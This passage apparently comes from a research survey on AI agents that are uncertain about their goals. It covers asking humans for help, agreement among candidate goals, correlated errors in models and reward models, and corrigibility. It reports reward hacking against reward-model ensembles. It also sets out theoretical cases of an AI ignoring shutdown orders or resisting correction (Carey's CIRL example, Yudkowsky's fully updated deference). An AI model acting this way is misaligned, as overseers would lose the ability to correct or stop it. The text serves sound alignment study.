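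Mindermann and colleagues tested their method on choosing among 100 flights and on navigating a small grid, with a program standing in for Alice. When Alice chose one reward from the whole list, as in the original method, the agent learned which one worked best in training but little about how the others compared. The agent did better in new environments after as few as five small questions, even when they were chosen at random, and better still when they were chosen by information gain. Small questions also suit the unanimity rule because it depends on more than which action is best.

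However, the method can't find the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment, such as lava when the training maps contain only dirt and grass. The agent would have to ask about a map that contains lava. In another test, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the agent considered only simple sums. It became confident after a series of answers but still did badly in new environments.

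### One bit of feedback in CoinRun

The *CoinRun* experiment shows how much a single human answer can help when the candidate rewards include the right one. Armstrong and colleagues first trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then collected images from 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward information. From these images, ACE produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between two images, each typical of a high score under one candidate. The agent then trained on the new kind of level for 100,000 steps, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

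The researchers tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place, along with three other agents.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after the person's choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat the simple move-right policy by only 3.63 percentage points, possibly because it was better at dodging monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it, while the agent that had asked a human went back for the coin. The standard agent had no practice on the new levels, which could explain part of the 12.57-point gap between these two agents.

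Averaging does not restrict an agent to the agreement region, although Armstrong and colleagues call the averaging agent "prudent". If the agent can't reach both the coin and the wall, it can settle for one of them and earn half the reward. Value agreement with a tolerance below 1 would allow only outcomes in which the agent gets both or neither. Unanimous improvement would forbid nothing in this game, because standing still is worth 0 under both rewards and no plan is worth less. The game therefore doesn't test cases where an action is good under one interpretation and harmful under the other, as with the bonuses for cheerful survey answers.

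### Imitating a person and deferring when unsure

A person can also answer by showing what they would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an agent that imitates a demonstrator and lets that person decide when its leading models of them disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wanted guarantees for situations that never restart, such as a sales representative's relationship with a client.

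The agent starts with a list of possible demonstrators and updates their probabilities each time it sees the real one act. It then goes down the list from the most probable model, keeping each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total for that model and those above it. If three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, it keeps the first two. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these leading models gives:

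$$\pi(a) = \min_{i \in \text{top}} \pi_i(a).$$

These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the agent defers with the remaining probability. Suppose one model predicts actions A and B with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other with 0.6 and 0.4. The agent picks A 60% of the time, picks B 10% of the time and defers 30% of the time. If each model were certain of a different action, the agent would always defer.

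The main assumption is that the list includes a model of the real demonstrator. If $w$ is the probability the agent gave that model at the start, the model stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. With $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, this lower bound is 90%. Events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge then stay unlikely with the agent in charge, provided the world responds the same way to both.

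Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent defers less and less often. If $\theta_t$ is its probability of deferring at step $t$ and there are $|A|$ actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \theta_t^3 \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big).$$

With two actions and the values above, the limit is about 4.8 trillion, so in theory the agent could defer at every step for longer than anyone would wait.

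The agent did far better in a small simulation. The demonstrator worked for a travel agency and chose restaurants for three clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The agent considered about half a million possible demonstrators. Over 32,768 steps, it deferred about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation at three-eighths of the steps, so the agent deferred on about 4% of the recommendations. However, the real demonstrator was among those the agent considered, and Cohen and colleagues accept that this assumption is often unrealistic.

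An imitator asks only when its models predict different actions, so it never asks which of two goals a person has if both would lead them to act in the same way. This saves the person's time, but the imitator can't do better than the person it copies.

### Avoiding irreversible mistakes

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids the Bayesian updating that Cohen and colleagues use, because it can be impractical in complex environments. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action carries some chance of a catastrophe, meaning a mistake that can't be repaired. The agent never learns how large that chance was, because in the real world people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

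Access to a mentor isn't enough by itself to avoid catastrophe. In one version of the argument, the agent faces a million situations spread over 10,000 regions and must choose between two actions in each situation. Knowing the safe action in one region doesn't help it identify the safe action in another. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the regions and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess has only about a one in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. But if half its guesses are wrong, it makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly one in 77,000, whereas the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

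The guarantee therefore needs two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough to learn, which rules out the example above. The second is *local generalisation*, which means that if the mentor chose an action in one situation, taking it in a similar situation is nearly as safe as taking the right action there. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer.

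The agent learns to predict the mentor's actions. Before it takes a predicted action, it finds the most similar situation in which it saw the mentor choose that action. If even that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the risk of each one. Over a long enough period, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

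Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that also have to earn rewards and whose actions affect what happens next. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two doors, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. Some theories compare an agent with an ideal one that starts from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent behind the wrong door counts as doing as well as possible. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's whole path with the one the mentor would have taken, so the mistake counts against the agent at every later step.

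How often the agent has to ask depends on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over $T$ steps, the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constant factors, an agent that takes a million steps would ask on 3% of them if $n = 1$, on 53% if $n = 10$ and on 93% if $n = 100$. These figures are for an agent that starts with no data, and past examples could reduce them considerably.

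The similarity check is the harder problem in practice. The proof assumes that the agent measures similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Like a support constraint, the check also flags unfamiliar situations where the candidate goals agree, so the agent may ask unnecessarily.

### Knowing when to ask

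In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ordinary CoinRun agent can recognise that it needs help. They trained it with the coin at the right-hand end of each level, then moved the coin. An expert agent trained on the new levels stood in for a human supervisor.

In the first tests, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. This helped it get the coin more often, but it asked mostly after passing the coin and reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely at the coin itself. In later tests, it asked when a detector flagged unusual inputs, using either the screen or the agent's internal representation of it. The version based on the internal representation worked better, but the timing of its questions was unrelated to whether the coin was in view. Asking at random times clearly beat the methods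 based on action uncertainty and roughly matched the detector, probably because some of the random questions came early in the level.

Trinh and colleagues trained two policies for asking on the test levels themselves, to find out what a good one would look like. One took the screen as input, and it asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the agent's internal representation as input. It asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, and it tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers concluded that the agent's internal state may not represent the coin at all. That conclusion may be too strong, since Langosco and colleagues found that the coin had some influence on similar agents. But if an agent has learned only to go right, it has no uncertainty about its goal to measure. The agent in the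 *CoinRun* experiment could ask a useful question because ACE had found a second candidate goal.

Asking at random also did well in a larger comparison. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back, across 19 environments that included mazes, video games and robot manipulation. The agents had mastered their training tasks alone and had never worked with an expert before the test.

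No method was best in more than three environments. Asking with a fixed probability was among the most successful, if the researchers tuned the probability beforehand. To tune it without access to the expert or the test, they had a deliberately undertrained agent ask the fully trained one for help on the training tasks. The results predicted test results well in most environments. The bigger weakness was that the methods were limited to simple rules, such as asking when confidence falls below a threshold. In ten environments, much better policies existed that no such rule could express.

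#### Confident errors

An agent that learns from labels can also ask about the wrong cases if it chooses them by uncertainty. *Active Learning of Robust Models* illustrates this with a classifier that uses two features. One determines the correct label, and the other is only correlated with it, like the background in photographs of birds. Because the features usually agree in the training data, the classifier relies on a blend of them. It then makes confident errors in a large region where they indicate different labels. A learner that asks about its least certain cases never asks about those errors, and requests labels for cases it already gets right.

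The paper's remedy uses information about where each example came from, such as the camera or the hospital. The learner averages its uncertainty over the examples from each source and requests labels from the source with the highest average. On coloured digits, where colour usually but not always predicted the label, it needed 106 labels to reach 70% accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. Asking about the single images it was least certain of took 736 labels, and random choice never reached 70%. So choosing by uncertainty beat choosing at random in this test, unlike in CoinRun. The remedy loses its advantage as the sources become more alike, and it can't help if no source contains the unusual cases.

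Comparing candidates that rely on different features, such as the heads DivDis trains, can also reveal these errors, because the candidates can disagree about a case even when each is confident.

### Clarifying questions from language models

Language-model agents can ask for clarification in plain words, but often don't. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) took agents partway through household, science and shopping tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The instructions allowed each model to act or ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol carried on acting in 81.3% of its responses in the household tasks, 36.7% in science and 94.6% in shopping. Some histories contained clues about what to do next, so carrying on could be reasonable. But in some responses, the model noted that the task was missing and acted anyway.

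Research surveyed in *AgentAbstain* found that models struggle to write good clarifying questions even when they detect an ambiguity. It also found that they ask too rarely as conversations get longer and tend to invent missing details when using software tools.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that telling a model to ask isn't enough. Their models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information, so they trained models in how to ask and when to ask at the same time. They rewarded each question by how much the user's reply raised the probability that a separate, fixed model gave to the correct answer, which taught the model how to ask. They also added a bonus or penalty that depended on whether the request was ambiguous, to teach it when to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information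 Gain* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents that use software tools, scoring each question by how far the reply shifts the model's beliefs towards the user's true goal.

These rewards resemble the information gain used for Alice's flights, except that the trainers already know the right answer and can measure whether a question helped. Labeling a request as ambiguous does not show how harmful a mistake would be, so an agent that can delete files would have to weigh that separately. And if the user has not decided what they want, the trainers have no right answer to use.

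### Wrong answers and undecided people

People may misjudge exactly the cases an agent asks about, because the candidates tend to disagree in situations that nobody has met before. Suppose that in the 70–30 example the person answers correctly with probability $a$, whichever interpretation is right. An agent that acts on every favourable answer averages

$$7a - 15(1-a).$$

At 90% accuracy, the average gain from asking is 4.8 instead of 7, and at about 68% it is zero. If the agent believes the person is 90% accurate but the true figure is 60%, it does 1.8 worse on average by asking than by never asking, before subtracting anything for the act of asking. A majority vote of three such people raises the accuracy only to about 65%, and only if their mistakes are independent.

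The guarantees don't protect against this. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly, and Plaut and colleagues promise only that the agent will be almost as safe as its mentor. The experiments don't measure it either, because Mindermann, Trinh, Danesh and their colleagues all used programs in place of people. Danesh and colleagues warn that their simulated experts may lack the variability and biases of human ones.

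Asking the human easier questions may help. Mindermann and colleagues point out that it can be hard to choose between two reward functions that lead to very different kinds of bad behaviour. As an alternative, they let the person set the weights of one or a few features while the rest stay fixed, and see what each change does. They had not yet tried this with real users.

If the person has no settled view, even careful answers can mislead the agent, because these methods assume that a true reward exists and treat any inconsistency as noise. Suppose the office manager has never decided whether happiness means what the staff report or what they feel. The agent starts by considering both interpretations equally likely, assumes that each answer is 90% reliable, and asks the question in eight different ways. If five answers favour reported happiness and three favour felt happiness, the agent becomes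 almost 99% sure that the manager means reported happiness. But a manager with a settled view and 90% reliability would give three or more answers that contradict that view only about 4% of the time. An agent that checked for this could treat the inconsistency as evidence that the manager is undecided, keep both interpretations, and continue to act only where they agree.

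## Agreement among candidates that are all wrong

An agent that asks only where its candidates disagree will never ask about a mistake they all share. Suppose it has five candidate interpretations, and each gives the wrong answer in 20% of yes-or-no cases. If their mistakes are independent, all five are wrong in $0.2^5$, or 0.032%, of cases. If a shared flaw makes all five wrong in the same 5% of cases, they are all wrong more than 150 times as often.

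The agent acts on unanimous verdicts, so the relevant error rate is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. If the candidates' mistakes are independent, that share is about one in 1,000. If the candidates share the blind spot and their mistakes are independent elsewhere, it is about 11%. Adding candidates then raises that share, because correct unanimity becomes rarer while the blind spot stays the same size. With 20 candidates, about 62% of the few remaining unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

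Candidates can share a blind spot for several reasons, which need different remedies:

- The hypothesis class may omit the intended goal. If a robot considers only linear rewards on the colours of cells, every reward on its list may be wrong about lava, however much data it has. Its builders have to widen the class.
- The training data may never have varied the relevant feature. The class may include the right goal, but nothing leads training to find it, as when an AI that has seen only happy humans replaces them with smiling robots. Examples that vary the feature would help.
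- The candidates may come from the same pretrained model and inherit its habits. This may be one reason why Benoit and colleagues gained nothing by adding more heads to a network. The builders need candidates with different origins.

### Independently written programs

Engineers were using a version of the agreement rule by the 1980s. Swedish State Railways ran two separately written programs to control traffic around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs gave different results. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between two programs would disconnect the system that moved the slats and flaps. Such systems are safe only if the programs rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson (1986) describe both systems and test that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

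Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it. The program had to decide whether radar echoes justified launching an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

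Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Different teaching didn't prevent such mistakes, since every shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both universities. They didn't think the specification was to blame.

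These counts somewhat overstate the danger. Each program produced 241 results per test, and any error counted as a failure, so two programs could fail on the same test with different outputs. An agent that required agreement would have noticed some of those cases.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. The most common fault was geometrical. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using different languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs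 in different languages where both had failures, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Combining programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed failures that occurred in only one program, but not those that several programs shared.

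Builders can't always measure how often shared failures occur. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming failures are independent where they must be extremely rare. To be 95% confident that shared failures occur less than once in a billion cases, builders would need about three billion test cases without a shared failure.

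### Shared errors in language models

Language models on a panel may make correlated errors even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested models on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. Builders who choose the best models for a panel may therefore also be choosing the most correlated ones.

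Studies from 2026 found similar patterns:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the standard formula for averaging correlated errors, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent ones.
- Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five came from one model. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as values at the limits of what the problem allowed.
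- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models. On questions that some of them got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a rule requiring all of them to agree would have given a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. But it would have abstained whenever a single model disagreed.

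A system that *learns* from agreement can make a shared error permanent. Some training methods need no correct answers because they reward a model for giving whatever answer it gives most often. Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, point out that such a model can settle on a popular wrong answer. Their remedy is to make the model's favourite responses temporarily less likely and have it answer again. If an answer's share of the responses is $p_0$ before the change and $p_1$ after it, its score is

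$$\frac{2p_0p_1}{p_0+p_1}.$$

An answer that falls from 60% to 10% scores 0.17, while a rival that rises from 30% to 40% scores 0.34 and wins. Across eight benchmarks, one model averaged 50.9% with this method, only slightly more than the 50.2% it averaged when trained on its plain majority answers. It averaged 53.5% when trained on correct answers.

### Reward models that reward the same tricks

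Factual questions and programming problems have correct answers that don't depend on what anyone wants. Reward models are closer to candidate interpretations of a goal because they learn what people prefer. A language model trained against a reward model may produce outputs that score well but that people wouldn't like, which is called reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* tested whether using a group of reward models could prevent it.

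The researchers pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch, each with a different random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave them 25 reward models for every task and model size, all about equally accurate on ordinary test data. They compared groups of five reward models that had separate pretraining with groups of five that shared it.

In one test, reward models picked the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model compared the pick with an unselected summary. The larger model rated the pick higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made it, 87.3% when a group of models with the same pretraining did, and 90% when the group's models had different pretraining.

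Even in the more varied groups, the reward models shared some mistakes. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of answers were lists, among both those people preferred and those they rejected. After training against a group of separately pretrained reward models, the assistant used lists about half the time. Summaries doubled in length in one task, and in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. The reward models all gave higher scores for these changes.

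Taking the lowest score in the group doesn't solve this, because the lowest score is still high when every model overrates the same output. The researchers suggest that groups of models capture uncertainty well for borderline outputs but underestimate it for outputs far from the training data, where the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Training a language model against such a group pushes it towards these distant outputs.

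Pretraining several models is expensive, so later researchers have looked for cheaper alternatives. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including one network with several output layers, small trainable adapters, and averaging the parameters of several reward models. These save money largely by sharing a pretrained model, so its blind spots remain.

### When an agent stops deferring

Some researchers hope that an agent uncertain about its goal will let people correct it. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), also called an assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is, and learns about it from what the person does. If the person tries to switch the robot off, this is evidence that its plan is bad, so it has a reason to comply. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the robot can lose this reason if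 its set of possible rewards is wrong.

In Carey's example, the person's reward depends on a number $\theta$ that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which. A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is either 2 or −50. A safe action is worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54.

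The risky action scores higher than the safe one and higher than shutting down under both of the faulty robot's candidate rewards, so the unanimity rule would permit it. Nothing the person says about $\theta$ can change the robot's choice, so it ignores an order to shut down. A sign error and $\theta = 1$ occur together 5% of the time. The person loses 2.5 points on average from this combination, more than they can gain from all the other cases.

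If the builders hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can get an average of 0.9 by asking for the safe action and shutting the robot down if it disobeys. This stops working if the robot can avoid the place where the button operates. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot shut itself down. Carey also tried giving the robot equal rewards for shutting down and continuing, but it still avoided the button for even a trivial gain.

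#### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *updated deference* that uncertainty fails to keep an agent correctable even without a programming error. Suppose an AI considers three goals equally likely, and each is worth 1 if fully achieved and 0 otherwise. If it guesses, its expected score is 1/3. If people who know the right goal would achieve 0.6 of it by themselves, the AI does better by letting them switch it off than by guessing. But it may do better still by avoiding being switched off, learning the goal by watching people, and then pursuing it more effectively than they could.

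Making people's behaviour less informative doesn't help. If what people do is good under all the remaining goals, the AI can probably find something better under all of them. If no observation could resolve its uncertainty, it will eventually average over the remaining goals and act as if it had a single fixed goal. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist correction now. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The problem is dangerous if the AI's goal is still wrong after it has learned all it can.

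*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives the example of an AI that is unsure only which colour of paperclip people want. Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley works on assistance games, replied in the article that an AI could be certain that people want paperclips only if its builders had given every other goal zero probability. He also argued that "keep observing" is an action people might have reasons to stop, so the AI should let them decide unless it is certain what they would choose. He added that if the AI's list of possible goals omits the true one but includes one that gives people 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts.

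Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up far from human values. The article concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct.

Carey's example weakens Russell's last reply, because a single wrong sign in a program can turn −50 into 54. A goal that looks almost right to its builders may not provide almost all the benefit. Russell's point about zero probabilities is stronger, but it holds only if builders include something close enough to the true goal, which they can't easily check.

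The agreement proposal has the same weakness. Each time the agent rules out a candidate, the agreement region can grow, and once only one candidate remains, the region covers everything, even if that candidate is wrong.

Later work makes correction depend less on the agent's uncertainty. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, including that people never request an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what they have observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) puts separate safety objectives ahead of the task. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that builders could verify and that would work despite errors elsewhere. A wrong list of goals would then matter less, as long as the agent had no reason to disable or bypass the module.

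### Checking for a missing goal

An agent may be able to notice that none of its candidate goals explains what a person does. Inconsistent choices can show that the office manager is undecided, but they can also show that her goal is missing from the agent's candidates. Suppose she actually cares about the staff's health, and of her ten choices between reported and felt happiness, six happen to fit reported happiness and four fit felt happiness. An agent that treats her choices as 90% reliable and compares only these two candidates again becomes almost 99% sure that her goal is reported happiness.

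To avoid this, the agent could reserve 1% of its probability for "none of these" and assume that, in this case, each option is equally likely. That 1% rises to about 27% after the ten choices, and to about 87% after 20 choices in the same proportions. A careless or undecided manager could produce the same pattern, so the agent should respond by asking for help rather than concluding that a goal is missing.

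A "none of these" hypothesis doesn't specify what the agent should do. Any action could be bad under an unknown goal, so a strict unanimity rule would always keep the default. An agent that maximises average utility across the candidate goals would ignore "none of these" if it had no utilities for it. A workable rule might be to stop whenever the probability of "none of these" rises above, say, 5%.

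Carey discusses a similar test by Milli and colleagues. Their robot obeys a person for a fixed number of steps and checks how well its model predicts the orders. If the predictions are poor, the robot obeys forever. But suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it represents both as "A". The person always orders the good one, so the robot predicts "A" perfectly, passes the test, and then always performs the bad one.

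These tests can detect a missing goal only if it has already affected the person's behaviour. If the training maps contain no lava, a list of rewards that omits lava can explain everything the person does.

### Choosing candidates that fail differently

Builders who can't afford to pretrain several models can combine existing ones. In tests by Nogueira and colleagues, using different models reduced shared failures much more than using different programming languages, and changing the prompt had little effect. With five programs, the pair of models whose failures overlapped least achieved 69% of the improvement that would be possible if failures were independent, but no combination beat the best single model.

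In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose models without testing them on questions with known answers. They compressed the responses of 38 models in pairs. Two responses share patterns if they compress much better together than separately. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of this similarity that came from using the same characters equally often.

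On ten benchmarks, shared failures averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance. When the pairs were instead grouped by how much the *meaning* of their responses differed, the average hardly varied between groups, from 0.141 to 0.139. Builders who pick models that seem to express different views might therefore choose badly. Even the least similar pairs shared more failures than chance would produce, and using different models can't reveal a feature that never varied in any of their training data.

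### Optimising less hard

Shared errors are more dangerous when the agent searches through more actions for the one that scores best. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's ordinary outputs is harmful but gets the highest score from every candidate. An agent that picks one output at random has a 0.01% chance of choosing a harmful one. If it picks the best of 64, the chance is about 0.6%, and with the best of 10,000 it is about 63%. An agent that searches every possible output will always choose a harmful one.

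If at most 1 in 10,000 ordinary outputs is harmful, a quantilizer that chooses at random from the top 1% of them has at most a 1% chance of choosing a harmful one. This limit applies to a single decision. With a 1% risk each time, the chance of at least one harmful choice over 100 independent decisions is about 63%.

The results in *Helping or Herding?* support lighter optimisation. Choosing the best of $n$ outputs can move a model only a limited distance from its ordinary behaviour. If KL divergence measures that distance, it is at most

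$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 3.2 for 64 outputs. Reinforcement learning moved the models much further. In some runs, the larger reward model's score then fell while the score used in training kept rising. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained groups. Penalising distance from the original model limits such failures, but it also discourages real improvements and doesn't correct the errors in the reward.

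To tell when optimisation has gone too far, builders need an evaluator that doesn't share the candidates' errors. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, and it missed some of the decline. A different language model that wasn't trained on those data detected more reward hacking.

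## How refining the world model shrinks the agreement region

An agent that learns to draw finer distinctions usually gets better at predicting the results of its actions. But each new distinction can also create a new way to interpret an old goal, so the agent may find fewer situations where all the interpretations agree.

In the factory with rubes (red cubes) and bleggs (blue eggs), an agent that can at first see only colour has one candidate interpretation, "count the red objects", and acts on everything it meets. Once it learns to see shape, "count the cubes" fits the training labels equally well, and the two candidates disagree about a red egg. The agent would previously have handled the egg as a red object, but now it has to stop because the candidates disagree.

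### Why old permissions can only disappear

Let $q(e^*)$ be the old model's description of a new situation $e^*$, which for the red egg is simply "red". Let $A$ be the set of old situations on which the old candidates $R_i$ all agree. An old candidate survives the refinement if the agent can still apply it through the old description, as $R_i(q(e^*))$. Suppose every old candidate survives and the agent adds some new ones, and let $A^*$ be the set of new situations on which the whole new list agrees. Then

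$$q(e^*) \in A \quad \text{for every } e^* \in A^*.$$

This holds because all the candidates on the new list agree about any $e^*$ in $A^*$. The old candidates are on that list, so $R_i(q(e^*)) = R_j(q(e^*))$ for every pair of them, which means $q(e^*)$ is in $A$.

The result also holds when the builders allow a tolerance, because adding candidates can't reduce the largest gap between any two of them. It holds for the unanimity rule too, since a longer list only adds conditions an action must meet.

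The proof covers only new situations that the old model could describe. If the refinement adds situations that the old model could not describe, the candidate interpretations may agree about some of them, so the agent could lose old permissions and still have more permitted actions overall.

### How much the region shrinks

Suppose $n$ yes-or-no features always matched in training, and each is a candidate interpretation of the goal. The features all agree in two of the $2^n$ possible combinations, all "yes" and all "no". With colour, texture, shape and glow, they agree in 2 of 16 combinations.

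Candidates that combine features, such as "count the objects that are both red and cubic", don't shrink the region any further, because any candidate that fits the training data must label ordinary rubes and ordinary bleggs correctly. The region is therefore the same whether the agent considers only the $n$ single features or every possible rule based on them.

But counting combinations overstates the loss, because it gives a red, furred, glowing cube the same weight as an ordinary rube. Suppose instead that, after training, each feature after the first differs from it in 1% of cases, independently of the others. All $n$ features then match with probability $0.99^{\,n-1}$.

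| Matched features | Share of combinations | Share of cases encountered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 91% |
| 11 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 101 | practically 0% | 37% |

The last column is 1 minus what Daniels and colleagues call the mix rate. It depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If a single fault in the factory altered all the further features, they would all differ from the first in the same 1% of cases, and agreement would stay at 99% however many features there were. If no two of them ever differed from the first in the same case, 101 features would leave no agreement.

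### Agents that make rare cases common

A departure rate of 1% applies to the cases an agent meets while it does not influence which features occur together. Suppose it costs $5 to make a rube and $1 to paint a blegg red, and one object in a million is a red blegg. An agent that maximises the number of red objects on a fixed budget will paint every blegg it can find, and red bleggs will soon be common.

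If "count the cubes" is on its list, an agent that follows the agreement proposal leaves the bleggs alone, but it gives up its easiest option. This may be typical, since producing one feature by itself is often easier than producing all of them. A region that covers 90% of the cases encountered may therefore contain far fewer than 90% of the plans that look best under any single candidate interpretation. If "count the cubes" is missing from the list, the past rarity of red bleggs offers no protection.

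People can also break a causal relationship just by relying on it. Kummerfeld and Danks (2013), in *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference*, give the example of penicillin, which for years reliably reduced staph infections. After companies began to mass-produce it, resistant strains became more common, and the drug's average effect on staph fell. An agent that acts only where its candidate goal interpretations agree could likewise make agreement rarer.

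### When the region keeps its size or grows

If a refinement improves the agent's predictions but adds no features or situations, the candidates still agree about the same situations, but they may no longer agree about the same plans. The delivery robot's two goals stopped favouring the same route when the one-way system changed. The same could happen without any change to the roads if the robot discovered that it had been wrong about where the bridge led.

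New features don't shrink the agreement region as long as they keep matching the old ones. In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent learns to distinguish red, reddish purple, bluish purple and blue. If rubes come only in the first two colours and bleggs only in the last two, "red or reddish purple" still picks out the same objects as "cube". The agent can now describe more combinations of colour and shape, but the new ones that would make the goal interpretations conflict never occur.

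New labels can make the region grow. Suppose the agent has ten matched features as candidates and finds an object that is a rube under five and a blegg under the other five. A person's label for that object rules out five candidates. The remaining five agree on 2 of their 32 combinations, so the region grows from 0.2% of combinations to about 6%. Four such labels are always enough to reduce ten candidates to one.

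This works only because the list of candidate rules is short. If the agent considers every possible rule based on the ten features, an answer about one combination settles none of the others, and the agreement region grows only from two combinations to three. Builders who want human answers to expand the region as fast as refinement shrinks it therefore need something like Armstrong's restriction to simple, natural candidates.

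### New candidates against new labels

In the long run, the size of the region depends on how many candidates the agent gains per label. Suppose the first feature is the intended goal, each rival differs from it in 1% of cases, independently of the others, and people always answer correctly.

If the agent starts with 100 rivals and gets labels for random cases, each label has a 1% chance of eliminating each remaining rival. After 100 labels, about 37 rivals are left, and the candidates agree on about 69% of cases. After 200 labels, about 13 are left, and the candidates agree on about 87% of cases.

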